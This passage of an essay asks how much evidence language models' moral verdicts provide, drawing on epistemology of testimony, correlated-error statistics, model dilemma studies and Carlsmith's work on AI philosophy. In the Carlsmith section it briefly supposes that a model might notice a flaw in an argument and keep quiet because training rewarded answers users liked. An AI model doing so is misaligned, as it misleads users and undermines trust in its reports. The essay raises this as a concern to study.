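When two traditions share a view, a model's endorsement of it is further evidence only if the model is more likely to endorse such views when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose the traditions are independent and each is right 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, their agreement raises the probability that the view is right to 0.845. If the model endorses shared views 95% of the time when they are right and 90% of the time when they are wrong, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, which raises the probability to 0.852. A third independent source that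 was right 70% of the time would raise it to 0.93.

Where the traditions disagree, as Confucius and Han Fei do about the sheep, the model's verdict has to follow one of them. In another of Barnett's examples, a student tosses a coin to decide which of two good students to copy, so his answer adds no evidence once theirs are known. If the wording of the prompt decides which author the model follows, its verdict likewise adds no evidence once both authors' views are known.

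Dependence can also make agreement stronger evidence. Barnett describes two students who look for chances to disagree and are never both wrong. If each is right 70% of the time, they agree on only 40% of questions, but they are always right when they agree. Real thinkers never fit this pattern exactly. Still, Han Fei attacked the Confucians, so a claim that he and Confucius both accept has better support, other things being equal, than one that Confucius shares with his follower Mencius.

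The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, holds that dependent opinions can sometimes be evidence. She distinguishes people who parrot a source from those who rely on it "autonomously", by assessing its reliability and watching for evidence against it. Barnett considers a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answers but catches half of her mistakes. If Beth is right 70% of the time and Chad never changes a correct answer, they agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 and on the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.7/0.85, or about 82%, almost as high as if two independent students had agreed. Barnett accepts this result, because nobody could have been certain in advance that Chad would agree.

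A model that learned everything from other people could still add considerable support if it were good at catching their mistakes, but the evidence isn't encouraging. In the *MoReBench* experiment with experts' opposing arguments, three reasoning models usually agreed with whichever argument the researchers inserted. Barnett notes that if Beth would have persuaded Chad with a bad argument too, the fact that he was persuaded is weak evidence. A more direct test would be to plant flaws in some unpublished moral arguments, then count how many flaws a model finds and how many sound arguments it wrongly rejects.

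### How many opinions eight models amount to

Asking more models might get around this. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) put five classic dilemmas to models from eight companies in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*. The revised version covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and four others. They first asked each model to analyse the case, then pressed it for a choice if necessary.

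| Dilemma | What the eight models chose |
| --- | --- |
| Trolley: pull the lever? | 7 yes, 1 declined to choose |
| Trolley: push the man off the footbridge? | 6 no, 1 yes, 1 declined |
| Heinz: was stealing the drug justified? | 8 yes |
| Lifeboat: whom to leave behind? | 4 the artist, 3 the grandmother, 1 the sailor |
| One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate or defect? | 7 defect (one after first choosing to cooperate), 1 declined |

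In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. All eight models also ranked five moral concerns, putting care and fairness in the top two places and purity last.

Models from eight companies agree that Heinz may steal the drug, but Neuman and colleagues don't treat this as eight independent judgements. They describe the models as largely trained on the same data and built on the same architectures, with differences of degree that are "not evidence of eight wholly independent moral traditions". The dilemmas are also famous enough that a model may repeat a well-rehearsed summary instead of making a judgement. And the details of the Heinz story push everyone towards the same answer, since the druggist charges an extreme price and Heinz has tried everything else.

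By Barnett's test, most of this agreement adds very little evidence. Anyone who knew how people usually answer the trolley problem could have predicted the first two rows fairly well. The models disagreed most about the lifeboat case, where they had to weigh one person's life against another's without a clear cue.

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of correlated opinions is worth. If n models make errors of the same size and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging the models reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of what it is for one model. With m independent models it would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

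m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight models count as eight independent ones if r, the average correlation between them, is 0, and as one if r is 1. If r is 0.8, they count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number of models, m, can never exceed 1/r, or 1.25 in this case.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r, the correlation between models' errors, for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives the nine models an effective number of about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have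 reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators were far more independent, with an effective number of 5.8 on the same questions.

Correlations are higher on some other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of fifteen small models estimating unfamiliar quantities correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme cases. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve it either. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a study of predicting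 the results of product experiments, sixteen votes from one model were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Nobody knows what r is for moral questions, because measuring errors requires an agreed set of right answers. The five recent models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* had an agreement score of about 0.78 on their verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That score isn't a value for r, since models that were always right would also agree perfectly. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* recommends checking whether models agree with each other more than they agree with the truth before treating a consensus as evidence, but this check is mostly unavailable in ethics.

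The value of r matters a great deal, though. If eight independent models were each right 70% of the time and all endorsed a view that started at 0.5, its probability would rise to 0.999. If they counted as only 1.2 independent votes, it would rise to about 0.74. (This is approximate, because the formula is for averages and not for votes.)

### A right verdict without the reasons

Many philosophers think that someone who just accepts a model's verdict lacks something, even if the verdict is right and the person knows that the model is reliable. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, gives the example of asking a friend about eating meat. Nobody minds if you take the friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but taking the friend's word that eating animals is wrong, without hearing any reasons, seems odd even if you gain knowledge that way.

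On Hills's account, you lack moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the son should keep quiet about the sheep can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, including in similar cases they haven't met before.

This is a useful description of what a model that only recalls its answers lacks, because argument-reconstruction and changed-fact tests already measure several of these abilities. Comparing a model's verdicts with people's does not measure them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that models closely match the majority of human annotators on moral verdicts but select different grounds for those verdicts than people do.

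Hills also thinks that understanding matters to the worth of an action. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills reports that Julia Markovits disagrees. For Markovits, acting on moral advice can be like taking a medicine because a doctor recommends it, which is a good reason to take it.

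*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues instead that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If so, a model could pass every test of explanation and still lack something that a person who has been betrayed or bereaved brings to a case.

None of this means people should ignore reliable moral advice. Hills accepts that some people do better to trust others, such as a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives at best knowledge, not understanding, but argues that something can be less than ideal without being bad. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. A model that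 explains its reasons and answers objections comes closer to cooperative testimony than one that just says "keep quiet".

### In defence of learned views

Learning a moral view from a text doesn't make it unjustified, whether the learner is a person or a model. In the table of probabilities, a second tradition that always copies the first leaves the chance unchanged at 0.70. A woman whose parents taught her that cruelty is wrong doesn't lose her justification when she remembers where she got the belief. The same is true of Epictetus, who learned much of his ethics from earlier Stoics.

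Kelly gives a further reason not to dismiss inherited views. People who get a belief from a common source can give it up later if it doesn't fit their experience, so it is some evidence for the belief when many reflective people keep it. For example, a Stoic pupil who loses a public office finds out whether Stoic advice about loss helps. A model doesn't test the advice this way, and training adjusts it to match texts and ratings whether or not the advice works. But its training data includes a great deal of writing by people who tried the advice, so it can pass on what they found.

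A model can also contribute an argument, whose merit doesn't depend on whether the model took it from a commentary or worked it out. Suppose a model produces the argument that a son whose father stole a neighbour's sheep should keep quiet, because a father who expects his son to testify will hide his wrongdoing from the person most likely to talk him out of it. Readers who don't know the argument's source can still ask whether fathers behave that way, how often sons dissuade them, and whether the neighbour gets the sheep back.

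A model's endorsement of an argument may still count as evidence after readers have the argument themselves. Kelly thinks other people's opinions matter more than John Stuart Mill allows, because we can misjudge an argument even when we have all of it, and it helps to know that somebody else examined it and found it sound. In a passage Kelly quotes, Mill says that other people's opinions have little weight for a thinker and mainly prompt us to look for the reasons behind them. For a model, the value of its endorsement again depends on how often it would have noticed a flaw.

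Correlated errors make agreement between models weaker evidence, but they don't make a good argument from one model any less useful. Eight models that count as only 1.2 independent votes may still be worth consulting, because one of them might produce a good objection that nobody had considered.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

Checking arguments is harder in ethics than in most subjects. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) asks what AI systems would need in order to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

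Carlsmith describes how philosophers go back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, revising either until the two fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. It lets people extend a concept like "wrong" to cases unlike the ones they learned it from, and sometimes change their minds about familiar ones, such as eating meat. He compares this with the problem a model faces when its inputs are unlike its training data. A model that relied on recall would do badly on such inputs.

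Carlsmith argues that a system needs both the capability to do this kind of philosophy and the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability by default, so he worries more about the disposition. A model might be able to find the weak point in an argument but not mention it, for instance because its post-training rewarded answers that users liked.

He also raises the possibility that good philosophy, and especially ethics, is partly specific to humans and not objectively correct. If the standard is what people would endorse after reflection, then the similar advice that Stoics and Confucians gave after reflecting on being overlooked is direct evidence of what meets it. A model's agreement could only help to predict what people would endorse, because the model isn't one of the people whose endorsement matters.

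Researchers could test such predictions by asking people to rate a model's argument about the sheep, showing them the strongest objections specialists can find, and asking for a second rating a week later. If support for the argument fell sharply, the model would probably have found something people like to hear rather than something they endorse on reflection.
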